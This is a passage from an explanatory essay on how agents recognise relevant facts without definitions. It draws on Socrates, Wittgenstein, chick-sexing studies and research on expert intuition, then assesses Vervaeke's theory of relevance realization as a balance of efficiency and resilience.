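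The philosopher Peter Geach attacked the principle in 1966 and called it the "Socratic fallacy", a name that is still used. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, sets out the two assumptions that Geach found in Plato's Socrates. The first is that anyone who knows they are correctly calling something T must be able to give a general criterion for being T. The second is that giving examples of T is no use for finding out what "T" means. Anyone who accepts both cannot begin to look for a definition, because they need a criterion to identify examples but cannot use examples to find that criterion. Geach replied that "we know heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use to express them, and that a set of examples is sometimes more useful than a definition.

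Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held this view. In the *Laches*, he accepts that soldiers who stand their ground are courageous, and asks what they have in common with people who are courageous in other ways. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith therefore think he required a definition only from someone who claims to judge such matters in general. Wolfsdorf disagrees, citing the *Hippias Major*, where Socrates has been praising some parts of speeches as beautiful and criticising others. A questioner asks how he can know which are which if he can't say what the beautiful is, and Socrates goes away angry with himself. These were ordinary judgments, so the demand for a definition seems to cover more than difficult cases.

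*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* defends Plato by pointing out that he connected knowledge with the ability to explain. On this view, people without a definition cannot *know* that an example is genuine, but they can still use it to look for one. This may well be a successful defence of Plato, but it also means that the principle doesn't count against the idea that agents can pick out relevant facts without a definition. A robot that correctly believes the bomb's position matters can save its battery whether or not Plato would call that belief knowledge.

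### Knowing cases before criteria

In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973), Roderick Chisholm gave a general defence of starting from cases. He distinguished the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know something. If we had to answer each question before the other, we could answer neither. Chisholm called people who begin with a criterion methodists and those who begin with cases particularists. He sided with the particularists because a criterion adopted before considering any cases would be arbitrary. He admitted that his position begs the question against a sceptic who doubts the cases.

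Anyone who tests definitions of relevance against Dennett's story is a particularist in this sense. We are more confident that the bomb is relevant and the colour of the walls is not than we are in any definition, and we would reject a definition that implied otherwise.

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether the things a word covers must all share a feature that a definition could state. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked what board games, card games, ball games and Olympic games have in common. Many have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win or lose, and patience has only one player. Wittgenstein compared the overlapping similarities between games to those between members of a family, some of whom may share a build, and others a nose or a way of walking, without all of them sharing any one feature. For example, if four things have the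 features AB, BC, CD and DE, each has something in common with the next, but no feature belongs to all four.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. He summarised the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can pick out one face among thousands without being able to say how. An earlier book of Polanyi's used the example of cyclists, who keep their balance by steering into a fall. For a given angle of lean, the curvature of their path is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

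Polanyi also mentioned a police method that lets witnesses convey much of what they know about a face by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. So a person who cannot describe something unaided may still be able to communicate it with the right help.

### Family resemblance in the laboratory

Psychologists tested Wittgenstein's idea on everyday categories. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, chose 20 members from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They asked 400 students to list the objects' attributes, with 20 students and a minute and a half per student for each object. Two judges then removed obvious errors. If students had listed an attribute for some objects but not for others that plainly had it, the judges added it to those too.

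In four of the categories, only one of the listed attributes applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. The shared attributes often did not distinguish their category from others. For example, people eat all the fruits, but they also eat many other things.

Rosch and Mervis then measured how strongly each object resembled the rest of its category. Each of an object's attributes added one point to its score for every member of the category that had that attribute, so an attribute shared by 15 of the 20 vehicles added 15 points to the score of each of those 15. Other students had already rated how well each object fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings were very similar, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean an identical order.

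When people heard about the experiment, they generally insisted that the members of each category must have many attributes in common, though they could not name any that survived counterexamples. Rosch and Mervis plausibly suggested that people were thinking only of the best examples, which makes it easy to believe that a definition is easy to find. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) shared 36 of the listed attributes, whereas the five least typical, which included skates and an elevator, shared two.

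These results show that people can use a category without having a list of defining features in mind. A definition could still exist, since the students had only 90 seconds and may have overlooked a common feature. A category can also have a definition even if some members are better examples than others. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) reports clear differences in typicality even for categories such as "things that can float", whose name states a necessary and sufficient condition. A basketball and a sailboat both meet the condition, but a sailboat spends much more of its time afloat.

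### Categories made for a purpose

The facts relevant to a task resemble the things a person would save from a burning house more than they resemble the members of a familiar category such as fruit. Barsalou's examples are children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. The dog has more in common with a wolf than with a stereo, and people would not normally group these four things together unless they had to decide what to save from a fire. Barsalou called such categories ad hoc because people construct them to achieve a goal.

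In one experiment, 12 students read short stories about people with goals. In one story, Roy had double-crossed the Mafia and needed to leave Las Vegas. The students marked which of six items belonged to a category such as "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia", and ranked all six from best example to worst. Agreement between their rankings was 0.87, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Some of that agreement was easy to reach because some items, such as staying in Las Vegas, plainly didn't belong. Among clear members of the categories alone, agreement was 0.54. The students were divided on some borderline items, such as moving to Reno.

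Barsalou also compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones. Students who rated examples for typicality agreed about as much on the ad hoc categories (0.56) as on the common ones (0.50). But when 20 other students each named the first four examples that came to mind, together they gave an average of 37 different answers for an ad hoc category and about 20 for a common one. Barsalou acknowledged that the ad hoc categories may simply have had more members, but he thought familiarity also played a part. People who agree about whether an item suits a purpose may still differ in what occurs to them, and an agent facing the relevance problem has to find the items as well as judge them.

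Later research found that the goal largely determines which examples seem best. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that typicality in these categories depends on closeness to an ideal, not on resemblance to the other members. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, although few foods reach it. Ideals also affect common categories. People judge how typical a vegetable is by how nutritious it is as well as by how much it resembles other vegetables.

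The encyclopedia also describes how people may construct such a category. Someone in Glasgow planning a holiday starts with a general idea of a trip, with the destination left open. The traveller then adds a constraint, such as being reachable by train, and a preference, such as having few changes, and Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris come to mind. On this account, the traveller has a condition that the members must meet, and could easily state it. The things worth saving from a fire also share a feature, since all are invaluable to the owner. But a stranger told to save whatever is invaluable would not know what to carry out of the house. A person can therefore have a correct general condition and still need some further ability to recognise what meets it.

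### Sexing day-old chicks

Philosophers and psychologists have often used chick sexers as an example of people who can recognise something without being able to say how. Hatcheries that produce eggs want to separate female chicks from males before paying to feed them, but visible differences such as the rooster's comb only appear after about a month. Professional sexers look inside the chick's vent at a bump called the bead, which is about the size of a pinhead. They classify about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases sexers say they have no idea how they decide.

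Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, investigated what chick sexers see. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in a set of published photographs. They noticed a simple difference within that region. The bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, he agreed that the difference was diagnostic.

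They then recruited 36 students and faculty members with no experience of the task and asked them to classify 18 photographs by sex, half of them male and half female. Next, those at one university spent about a minute reading instructions that explained where to look and described male beads as round, like a ball or watermelon, and female beads as pointed or flat. All participants then classified the same photographs again in a different order.

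| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices without instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | – |

After instruction, the novices also made much the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the instructions captured much of what the professionals were using.

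However, the novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bead to see how its shape changes. Biederman and Shiffrar estimated that on photographs with the usual mix of types, the instructed novices would score 89.8% and the professionals 84.1%. On live chicks, the professionals reported a best accuracy of about 99.4%.

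The difference between 90% and 99% accuracy matters a lot in this job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct answer and charged 35 cents for each mistake. For every 1,000 chicks, a sexer would earn $7.84 at 99.4% accuracy but owe the hatchery almost $27 at 89.8%. Professionals said they reached 95% in two or three months but needed years to learn all the rare types, some of which don't fit the simple rule. One minute of instruction therefore replaced much of the visual learning, but not the whole skill.

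The professionals could also explain their judgements better than their reputation suggests, and some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none recalled seeing simple diagrams during training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked the results, which passed on the skill without anyone needing to put the rule into words.

### Four possible situations

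An agent may recognise members of a kind without offering a definition in at least four situations:

1. Necessary and sufficient conditions exist and the agent knows them, but nobody has asked a question that brings them out.
2. Conditions exist and guide the agent's judgments, but the agent cannot report them.
3. Conditions exist, but the agent relies on imperfect cues to them.
4. No such conditions exist.

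Someone who sorts even numbers from odd ones usually knows the condition for being even, though they may never need to state it. English speakers say "a big red balloon" and not "a red big balloon", but few could state the rule that size comes before colour. Wittgenstein's examples suggest that the word "game" may have no defining conditions. This is uncertain, since the philosopher Bernard Suits argued in 1978 that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

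Chick sexers rely on imperfect cues. The shape of the bead is very good evidence of a chick's sex, but some females have beads that protrude. A chick is male or female because of its internal organs, and sexers who disagreed about an ambiguous bird would settle the matter by cutting it open.

The agent might say "I can just see it" in any of these situations, so the remark doesn't settle which one applies. An outsider's failure to find a rule doesn't settle it either. Biederman had looked on and off for almost two decades at a figure showing the chicks without working out the difference, and most of the psychologists he asked had also failed, even though there was a difference to find.

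To learn more, researchers have to do more than ask the agent. They can write down a candidate rule and check whether people who follow it make the same errors as the expert. They can change one feature at a time and see whether the expert's answer changes. They can also look for cases where a likely cue suggests the wrong answer, since an agent that relies on the cue should get those wrong. Showing that no conditions exist is harder, because someone may always find a better rule.

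People's success at picking out relevant facts therefore doesn't show which of the four situations they are in. Nobody making a midnight snack calculates the value of each piece of information, but people may notice imperfect signs, such as danger or surprise, that a fact could change what they should do.

### When recognition deserves trust

If an agent can't explain its judgments, others need another basis for deciding whether to rely on them. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied how experts make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two requirements for trusting an intuitive judgment. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, with practice and prompt,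 clear feedback.

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition, in which a cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory. The expert need not know what the cue is, but it must be possible in principle to specify it. Their example is nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't describe how they did it, but when researchers asked them about particular incidents, they found a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and a colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme.

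A valid cue only has to make the right answer more likely, so an agent can learn to recognise members of a category without a definition, even if the members share only a family resemblance. Whether agents can recognise relevance therefore depends less on whether it has a definition than on whether they have signs of it that are reliable enough in the situations they meet.

Recognition can also bring an option to mind without the person having to review the alternatives. Fire commanders usually came up with only one course of action, although Klein and two colleagues had expected them to compare two. The commanders imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another option only if they couldn't fix the first. Chess masters similarly notice promising moves without working through every possibility, drawing on an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 familiar patterns.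 This ability is close to what Dennett's robots lacked, although it takes years of experience to build up such a store of patterns.

Without valid cues, experience may make people more confident without making them more accurate. Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid, and confirmed them by feeling the patients' tongues. Because he didn't wash his hands, he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Kahneman and Klein conclude that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct.

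A formula based on a person's past judgments can be more accurate than the person. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used 11 personality test scores to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each score and used those weights to classify new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time. So the clinicians' inability to state a formula didn't show that their judgment was too subtle for one. But somebody had already chosen the 11 scores, so the study doesn't show that a formula could have selected what to measure.

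People often get especially poor feedback on their judgments of relevance. A traveller who overlooks a notice about a convenient bus walks home and never learns of the mistake, although a fire commander who ignores a sign of collapse may soon find out. We should therefore expect people to be better at noticing facts when ignoring them has quick and visible consequences. Skill in one task also may not carry over to another. Auditors, for example, may handle accounts receivable well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

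### Whether people know what guides them

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question how much people know but cannot report. In the research areas they reviewed, they found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences drive decisions. They mainly object that researchers often test awareness badly. A good test must be reliable, cover the information that produced the behaviour, take place during the behaviour or soon afterwards, and give people the cues they need to remember.

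Many experiments on learning without awareness test whether participants are aware of the wrong information. In some, participants study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and can then judge which new strings follow them, but cannot state the rules. They may have noticed only that some new strings resemble old ones. In that case, they cannot state the rules because they never learned them, and they might have been able to describe the resemblance if asked.

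How much insight people seem to have into their own judgments depends on how they are tested. In many studies, the importance that people say they give to each piece of information matches their decisions poorly. Clare Harries and colleagues instead tested whether 32 doctors could recognise how they had made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months after making the decisions, the doctors looked at 12 bar charts, one of which showed the weights implied by their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they had decided. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so the doctors had some insight into their judgments, though it was limited.

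Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) replied in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, accepting much of the advice about method but considering the scepticism about unconscious processes unwarranted. Newell and Shanks maintained their position in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*. Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks (2016) later strengthened the criticism of small studies in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*. They examined experiments in which people find a target faster when the surrounding display has appeared before. Most individual studies found no significant sign that participants recognised the repeated displays, but when Vadillo and colleagues pooled the results, participants recognised the displays somewhat better than chance.

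The criticism weakens tacit knowledge as evidence for a powerful unconscious mind, but it doesn't show that people must be able to define what is relevant before they can recognise it. The nurses may have been conscious of every sign they used and still have needed a skilled interviewer to help them list the signs. They were detecting infections correctly before the interviews began.

### What an agent needs instead of a definition

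An agent without a definition of relevance first needs to be reliable, which means attending often enough to the facts that matter in the situations it faces. This may be sufficient for a fixed task. For example, a vending machine that accepts genuine coins and rejects fake ones does its job without being able to learn.

But reliability depends on the environment. If a hatchery switched to a breed whose females had rounded beads, an experienced sexer would start making mistakes without feeling any less certain. A sexer who regularly had birds checked would notice the errors and could learn new signs. An agent in a large world cannot list in advance all the changes that might make its habits misleading, so it also has to be sensitive to correction. This means that evidence of a mistake shifts its attention in the right direction.

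Sensitivity to correction isn't enough by itself either. The uninstructed novices could learn to sex chicks, but they weren't yet good enough for a hatchery to employ them. An agent in a changing world therefore needs both to recognise what is relevant now and to respond to correction, and it can do both without a definition of relevance. Someone stuck on the puzzle of covering a chessboard with dominoes may need only the word "colour" to see what matters, and the nurses' trainees could learn from a list of warning signs that nobody claimed was complete.

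Philosophers such as John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy argue that moral judgment likewise does not depend on having a complete set of principles. Socrates was still right that explanations are valuable, since people who can say what they are looking for are easier to correct and can teach others faster. But correction comes too late if the first mistake is fatal, as it was for Dennett's robot R1. An agent facing that risk has to learn beforehand from teachers, other people's experience or imagined cases. Fire commanders, for example, spend years talking about fires they never fought.

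## How relevance realization is supposed to work

An experienced fire commander has learned to notice signs of danger, but that doesn't explain how the right sign comes to the commander's attention at the right moment. Vervaeke and colleagues try to describe the process responsible, starting with the requirement that no part of it can already tell what is relevant.

Vervaeke explains the restriction in a lecture transcribed in Petersonsphere's *Ep. 29 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. Imagining a little man in the head who looks at pictures from the eyes doesn't explain sight, because the little man also has to see the pictures. Dennett's robot R2D1 had the same flaw, since its tagging method already had to judge relevance.

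### What an explanation may not assume

Vervaeke argues that the mind does much of its selecting before it has any representations, the ideas or images that stand for things in the world. Following the philosopher John Searle, he holds that a representation always presents a thing under some aspect. A felt-tip marker has more true properties than anyone could list. Thinking of it as a thing to write with picks out a few of these, and thinking of it as a weapon picks out others. Comparing representations and selecting the useful ones therefore can't fully explain how the mind finds what is relevant.

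As evidence, Vervaeke cites experiments by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn in which people follow several shapes moving around a screen. They can point to where a red X has gone without noticing that it has turned into a blue square. Vervaeke concludes that the mind can keep track of an object before classifying it. That seems right, but in these experiments the researcher tells people which shapes to follow, so the results don't explain how anyone picks the shapes worth following.

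Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules of thumb run into a similar difficulty. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, without considering wind, spin or speed. But the fielder must first recognise that the ball is worth catching. If a second rule selects the first, something has to select the second, and so on without end.

The regress can stop if some early step needs no judgment. Training may have linked the sight of a ball in the air directly to running, much as a thermostat links temperature to a switch. Holland's classifier systems, which rely on rules that worked before, also satisfy the restriction. However, *A case for the Cognitive principle of relevance* points out that a rule's history is only a proxy for what the rule will contribute now. The restriction therefore allows a component that responds to something that usually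 accompanies relevance, but a theory that uses one has to identify the proxy and explain why it remains reliable in new situations.

### Efficiency and resilience

Vervaeke and colleagues try to explain relevance in terms of the resources that thinking uses. Truth and validity can't separate relevant deductions from irrelevant ones, because everything the robot R1D1 deduced about the walls was true and followed validly from what it knew. But each deduction also used time and battery power, and a system can register that use without understanding what the deduction is about. Resource use is therefore a promising starting point for anyone who wants to explain relevance without the little man.

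Riedl (2022), in *Rationality as Relevance Realization*, finds three guidelines in the 2012 paper by Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards. The theory should describe a mechanism, not a property that all relevant information shares. It should be economic, dealing with how an agent allocates resources and not with the meaning or grammar of symbols. And it should involve several competing learning strategies, because no single strategy suits every situation. On this view, the brain distributes attention, time and energy among competing demands without ever calculating relevance, and what an agent finds relevant depends on the resulting distribution.

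In *Episode 30*, Vervaeke calls the standards that govern this distribution "logistical", and the two main ones are efficiency and resilience. An efficient system gets its results with few resources, while a resilient one keeps working when conditions change, which usually takes spare capacity. Nine roads are enough to connect ten villages, but a flood that closes any one of them cuts the network in two. If the villages lie in a ring, a tenth road that completes the ring keeps them all connected when any single road closes, but it is unnecessary while the other nine are open.

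The two standards partly overlap. The notes in *Ep. 30* describe resilience as efficiency over the long term and across many situations. Much of the conflict is therefore between saving resources now and saving them over time as situations change. No fixed division of resources resolves this conflict in every situation, so the theory needs a way to keep adjusting the division.

### Opponent processing

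Vervaeke models this adjustment on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, gut and other organs without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for exertion, and its parasympathetic branch promotes rest and digestion. Without signals from either branch, a young adult's heart would beat about 100 times a minute, but at rest parasympathetic signals slow it to around 70.

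When the person stands up, blood collects in the legs and the pressure in the arteries drops. Pressure sensors in the artery walls send fewer signals to the brainstem, which then weakens the parasympathetic signals to the heart and strengthens the sympathetic ones. The heart speeds up, blood vessels narrow, and the pressure recovers. The sensors then fire more often, and the balance shifts back.

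This is an example of opponent processing. In a later lecture, Petersonsphere's *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke stresses that opponent processing does not produce a fixed average. A runner and a sleeper need very different heart rates, and a rate halfway between would suit neither. He proposes that thought works similarly. Pressure towards efficiency removes options, while pressure towards resilience keeps or creates variety, just as natural selection removes variants and mutation supplies them.

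The loop that controls the heart can adjust when a person stands up without any part of it recognising that this has happened. But it works only because evolution has supplied sensors for blood pressure and a level that the pressure returns to. If opponent processing also regulates what people attend to, it too needs something to measure and a standard for correcting the balance.

### Three trade-offs

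The 2012 paper describes three trade-offs, which Vervaeke presents as examples rather than a complete list. The first, cognitive scope, concerns how widely an agent applies what it has learned. An agent that compresses looks for what many cases have in common, as a scientist does when drawing a straight line through scattered points. The line may not touch any of the points, but the scientist can use it to predict cases that nobody has measured. An agent that particularises stays close to the details of the case at hand.

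Suppose a commuter wants to estimate the average journey time on rainy Tuesdays. Journey times have a variance of 100 from day to day, which means that a typical journey is about 10 minutes longer or shorter than average. The true average for rainy Tuesdays differs by 5 minutes from the average for all days. The commuter can use the records of 50 assorted journeys or only those from rainy Tuesdays. The expected squared error of the estimate is

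error = bias² + variance / n,

where n is the number of records, and the bias is the gap between the average that the records measure and the one the commuter wants.

| Records used | Bias² | Variance / n | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 assorted journeys | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| 2 rainy Tuesdays | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 rainy Tuesdays | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 rainy Tuesdays | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With only two rainy Tuesdays on record, the commuter gets a better estimate by ignoring the weather and the day of the week and pooling all the journeys. With four or more, the rainy Tuesdays alone give the better estimate. Whether the commuter should treat the rain as relevant therefore depends on how many records there are, even though the effect of rain on the traffic stays the same. It also depends on the size of that effect. If rainy Tuesdays differed from other days by only 1 minute, the pooled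 records would have an error of 3, and the commuter would need 34 rainy Tuesdays for those records alone to give a better estimate.

The commuter can also combine the two averages. With two rainy Tuesdays on record, the best mixture gives the rainy-Tuesday average a weight of about 35% and the pooled average 65%. If the two averages are independent, the expected squared error falls to about 17.5, which is lower than with either average alone. With ten rainy Tuesdays, the weight on the rainy-Tuesday average rises to 73% and the error falls to 7.3.

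Riedl describes similar results for harder problems. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared sophisticated methods of choosing investments with simply putting an equal share into each. For 25 investments, the sophisticated methods would have needed about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal shares. In another example, analysts estimate where a serial offender lives. The central point of the crime sites is more accurate on average than a more complex method when fewer than nine crimes are known. The complex method is better when there are more.

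Riedl also cites theorems by David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that no search method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. This supports Vervaeke's view that an agent needs more than one strategy. But the theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, including those with no pattern, so one method could still be best across the situations people actually meet.

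Vervaeke and colleagues call their second trade-off cognitive tempering. It concerns timing, particularly whether to exploit an option that already works well or explore a new one. Suppose a diner knows one restaurant worth 7 and has noticed a new one that is equally likely to be worth 4 or 9. On the last evening of a holiday, the familiar restaurant is the better choice, because the new one is worth only 6.5 on average. With ten evenings left, the diner should try the new one. If it is worth 9, the diner can keep going back, for a total of 90. If it is worth 4, the diner can return to the old one, for a total of 67. The average is 78.5, compared with 70 for ten familiar dinners. A notice outside the new restaurant is therefore relevant to a diner who is staying in town but hardly relevant to one who is about to leave.

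The 2012 paper suggests two established mechanisms that might push an agent in these directions. In temporal-difference learning, a system corrects an earlier prediction as soon as a later one disagrees with it. For example, a driver expects to be home in 30 minutes, but meets a queue after 10 minutes and now expects 35 more. The driver can revise the original estimate towards 45 minutes without waiting to arrive. This helps an agent exploit what has worked before. Inhibition of return has the opposite effect. People are slower to return their attention to a place they have just examined, which pushes their search towards new places.

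The third trade-off, cognitive prioritization, is about how to weight competing goals. A bird feeding in the open must divide its time between pecking at seeds and watching for hawks. Feeding becomes more urgent when the bird is hungry, and watching does when it hears an alarm call. The agent must also decide how much to concentrate on one goal or spread its efforts, which Vervaeke compares to flexible gambling. For example, a farmer with a full barn can risk planting only the crop with the highest average yield, but one who would starve after a bad harvest has good reason to plant two.

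Vervaeke treats the three trade-offs as the dimensions of a space. The agent's settings for them at any moment determine its position in that space, and relevance realization is its movement through the space as circumstances change. The account still needs a mechanism that can change the settings without a decision-maker inside the agent.

### Switching without a decision

Vervaeke and Ferraro's candidate is self-organising criticality, which the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987 with a model of a sandpile. Grains fall onto a grid, and any square that collects four grains passes one to each of its four neighbours. This can bring a neighbour to four grains as well and start an avalanche. Grains pushed past the edge of the grid fall off. After enough grains have fallen, the pile reaches a critical state without anyone adjusting it. In this state, the next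 grain may move nothing or may set off an avalanche across most of the grid.

In a simple model of a network, each active unit activates σ others on average. If σ is below 1, a single active unit sets off activity in an average of 1 / (1 − σ) units, counting itself. That is 2 units when σ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If σ is above 1, activity can grow until something stops it. Near the critical value of 1, a small input can therefore have a large effect, though most small inputs do not.

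The psychologist David Perkins used this idea to explain how people change what they are doing without deciding to, which he called "emergent activity switching". A pattern of brain activity reinforces itself until changing input makes it unstable, and after a brief disturbance, a new pattern forms. This could explain how a tennis player switches from defence to attack too quickly to deliberate. Perkins thinks that self-reinforcing patterns can also keep people stuck in foolish behaviour. In an unpublished manuscript, Zachary Irving, Vervaeke and Ferraro propose that the brain carries out relevance realization through self-organising criticality, by constantly balancing the integration of its parts against their specialisation.

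There is some evidence that brains operate near a critical state. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex, with the range of sizes that such a state would produce. That evidence isn't conclusive, because other processes can produce a similar range. Even if brains do operate near a critical state, this could explain how a switch happens without explaining why it is a switch to something useful. An avalanche rearranges a sandpile, but no arrangement is better or worse for the sand. If a disturbance in R1's circuits had drawn its attention away from the battery, it could have drawn it to the walls as easily as to the bomb.

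### Agent and arena

In Vervaeke's account, whether a switch is useful depends on how well the agent fits its surroundings. The *arena* is the part of those surroundings that bears on the agent's task. Jaeger and colleagues compare a paramecium, a single-celled organism, with a porpoise. Both live in water, but at the paramecium's size water is like thick syrup, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise glides and hardly feels the water's stickiness. Water is a different arena for each of them because they differ in size and in how they move.

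An arena contains affordances. The psychologist James Gibson introduced this term for what an environment allows an animal to do. A bottle affords grasping to an adult whose hand fits around it, but not to a newborn baby. In 1984 the psychologist William Warren found that people judged a step too high to climb without using their hands when it exceeded about 88% of their leg length. For someone with legs 80 cm long, that is a step of about 70 cm.

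Vervaeke says that being graspable belongs to neither the bottle nor the hand alone, because it depends on both. He argues that relevance is the same, so agents neither simply detect it in objects nor simply project it onto them. He coined the word "transjective" for such relations between an agent and its world. This view also explains why he chose the word "realization", which can mean both making something real and becoming aware of it. In *Here- and Now-ness*, an edited lecture presented by Lesser, Vervaeke applies the idea to consciousness. He describes how some things stand out to a person, who takes on a role in relation to them, and how affordances shift as the situation changes.

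Relevance depends on both the agent and the world, but this does not make it mysterious or subjective. Someone else could establish with a tape measure whether a particular person can climb a 70 cm step. Likewise, an observer could work out that the bomb was relevant to R1 even when R1 had failed to notice it. The decision-theoretic definition is already relational in this sense.

Vervaeke's more distinctive claim is that agent and arena shape each other over time. A person who learns to climb can treat a crack in a rock face as a handhold, which opens up routes and makes new goals possible. People also change their surroundings in ways that guide their later attention, such as by leaving an umbrella against the front door. *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind* develops this idea by treating constraints as structures that animals and their environments can reshape. A theory of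 attention that assumes a fixed list of options would miss these changes. But someone has to think of putting the umbrella by the door, which still leaves open how people find the relevant facts in the first place.

### What sets the balance

Much of the account comes from established models. Statisticians had already analysed the trade-off behind the commuter's problem, and AI researchers had studied exploration and temporal-difference learning. According to Petersonsphere, Lillicrap noticed that programmers were already using many of the strategies Vervaeke had in mind. Another example is the wake-sleep algorithm of Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in which a network alternates between learning from data and learning from examples it generates. Vervaeke takes this overlap as a sign that the theory is on the right track.

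The most original part of the theory is the claim that one conflict, between efficiency and resilience, underlies all these trade-offs. This claim is hard to make precise, as Vervaeke's example shows. He counts the hand as efficient because its owner uses it for almost everything, and a box of special tools as resilient because it covers unusual jobs. But a castaway who has lost the tools has only hands to rely on, which makes the hand look resilient. Similarly, the commuter's pooled average is easy to use and also the safer estimate when records are scarce. If either side of a trade-off can count as the efficient one, the general contrast adds little to the separate trade-offs.

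Vervaeke also argues that relevance realization is a single ability because it underlies general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many of these tests involve finding patterns or making sense of unclear problems. But these correlations don't establish that there is a single ability to realize relevance, because scores could also correlate if each test drew on a different sample of many small abilities, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916.

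Something has to set the balance between the two sides of each trade-off. The commuter doesn't know the 5-minute difference that the formula requires, but can set some journeys aside, predict them from the rest in several ways, and keep the method with the smallest errors. Statisticians call this cross-validation, and no step requires a judgment of relevance. Vervaeke suggests that organisms have comparable feedback, which strengthens settings that help the body maintain itself. An agent could therefore adjust its settings without a little man in charge of them.

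However, the commuter had already thought of sorting the journeys by rain and weekday. Suppose the records include 20 yes-or-no features of each journey, such as whether the commuter wore a hat. A rule for selecting journeys can require each feature, exclude it or ignore it, which gives 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. With only 50 journeys on record, many useless rules will fit the data by chance. The trade-off between compressing and particularising concerns how narrow the selection should be, so it gives no reason to choose rainy Tuesdays over an equally small group of journeys on which the commuter wore a hat.

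The theory is therefore more convincing about how an agent might adjust a balance than about where the candidate facts come from. In familiar surroundings, evolution and past learning may supply good ones. If R1 had seen many loaded wagons, compression could have led it to expect generally that whatever is on a wagon moves with the wagon. Thinking about the wagon might then have reminded R1 of the bomb without it having to check the walls. In unfamiliar surroundings, more exploration would give the robot more facts to examine, but it would still need a way to choose among them.

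Jaeger and colleagues, who include Vervaeke, also acknowledge that the economic account takes an agent's goals for granted and still treats the allocation of resources as an algorithm. Other theorists try to set the balance through precision weighting, which relies on the brain's estimate of how reliable its prediction errors are. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) doubts that this approach has worked so far and concludes that no framework in cognitive science has resolved the problem of relevance.

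### What would count against the account

If an agent generalises, a defender of the theory can say the balance favoured compression, and if it sticks to details, they can say the balance favoured particularising. Because this explanation fits both outcomes equally well, it predicts neither. To test the theory, researchers need to work out where the balance should lie before they see what the agent does.

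One way to do this is to use the commuter example, varying the number of rainy Tuesdays on record, the size of the difference and the daily variation, and asking people to predict the next journey. People who balance the two sources well should rely more on the specific records as these accumulate, and sooner when the difference is large. If people's predictions stayed the same whatever the researchers varied, that would count against the theory's account of scope.

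Success in such a test would still not show that opponent processing was responsible, because a single mechanism can balance two aims. The best mixture of the commuter's two averages comes from a single formula, which a single learning process could approximate. The heart offers direct evidence of two opponents, because a resting person's pulse rises when the drug atropine blocks the parasympathetic signals. Comparable evidence about scope would come from suppressing compression while leaving particularising intact, and from suppressing particularising while leaving compression intact.

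## Relevance as the weighting of prediction errors

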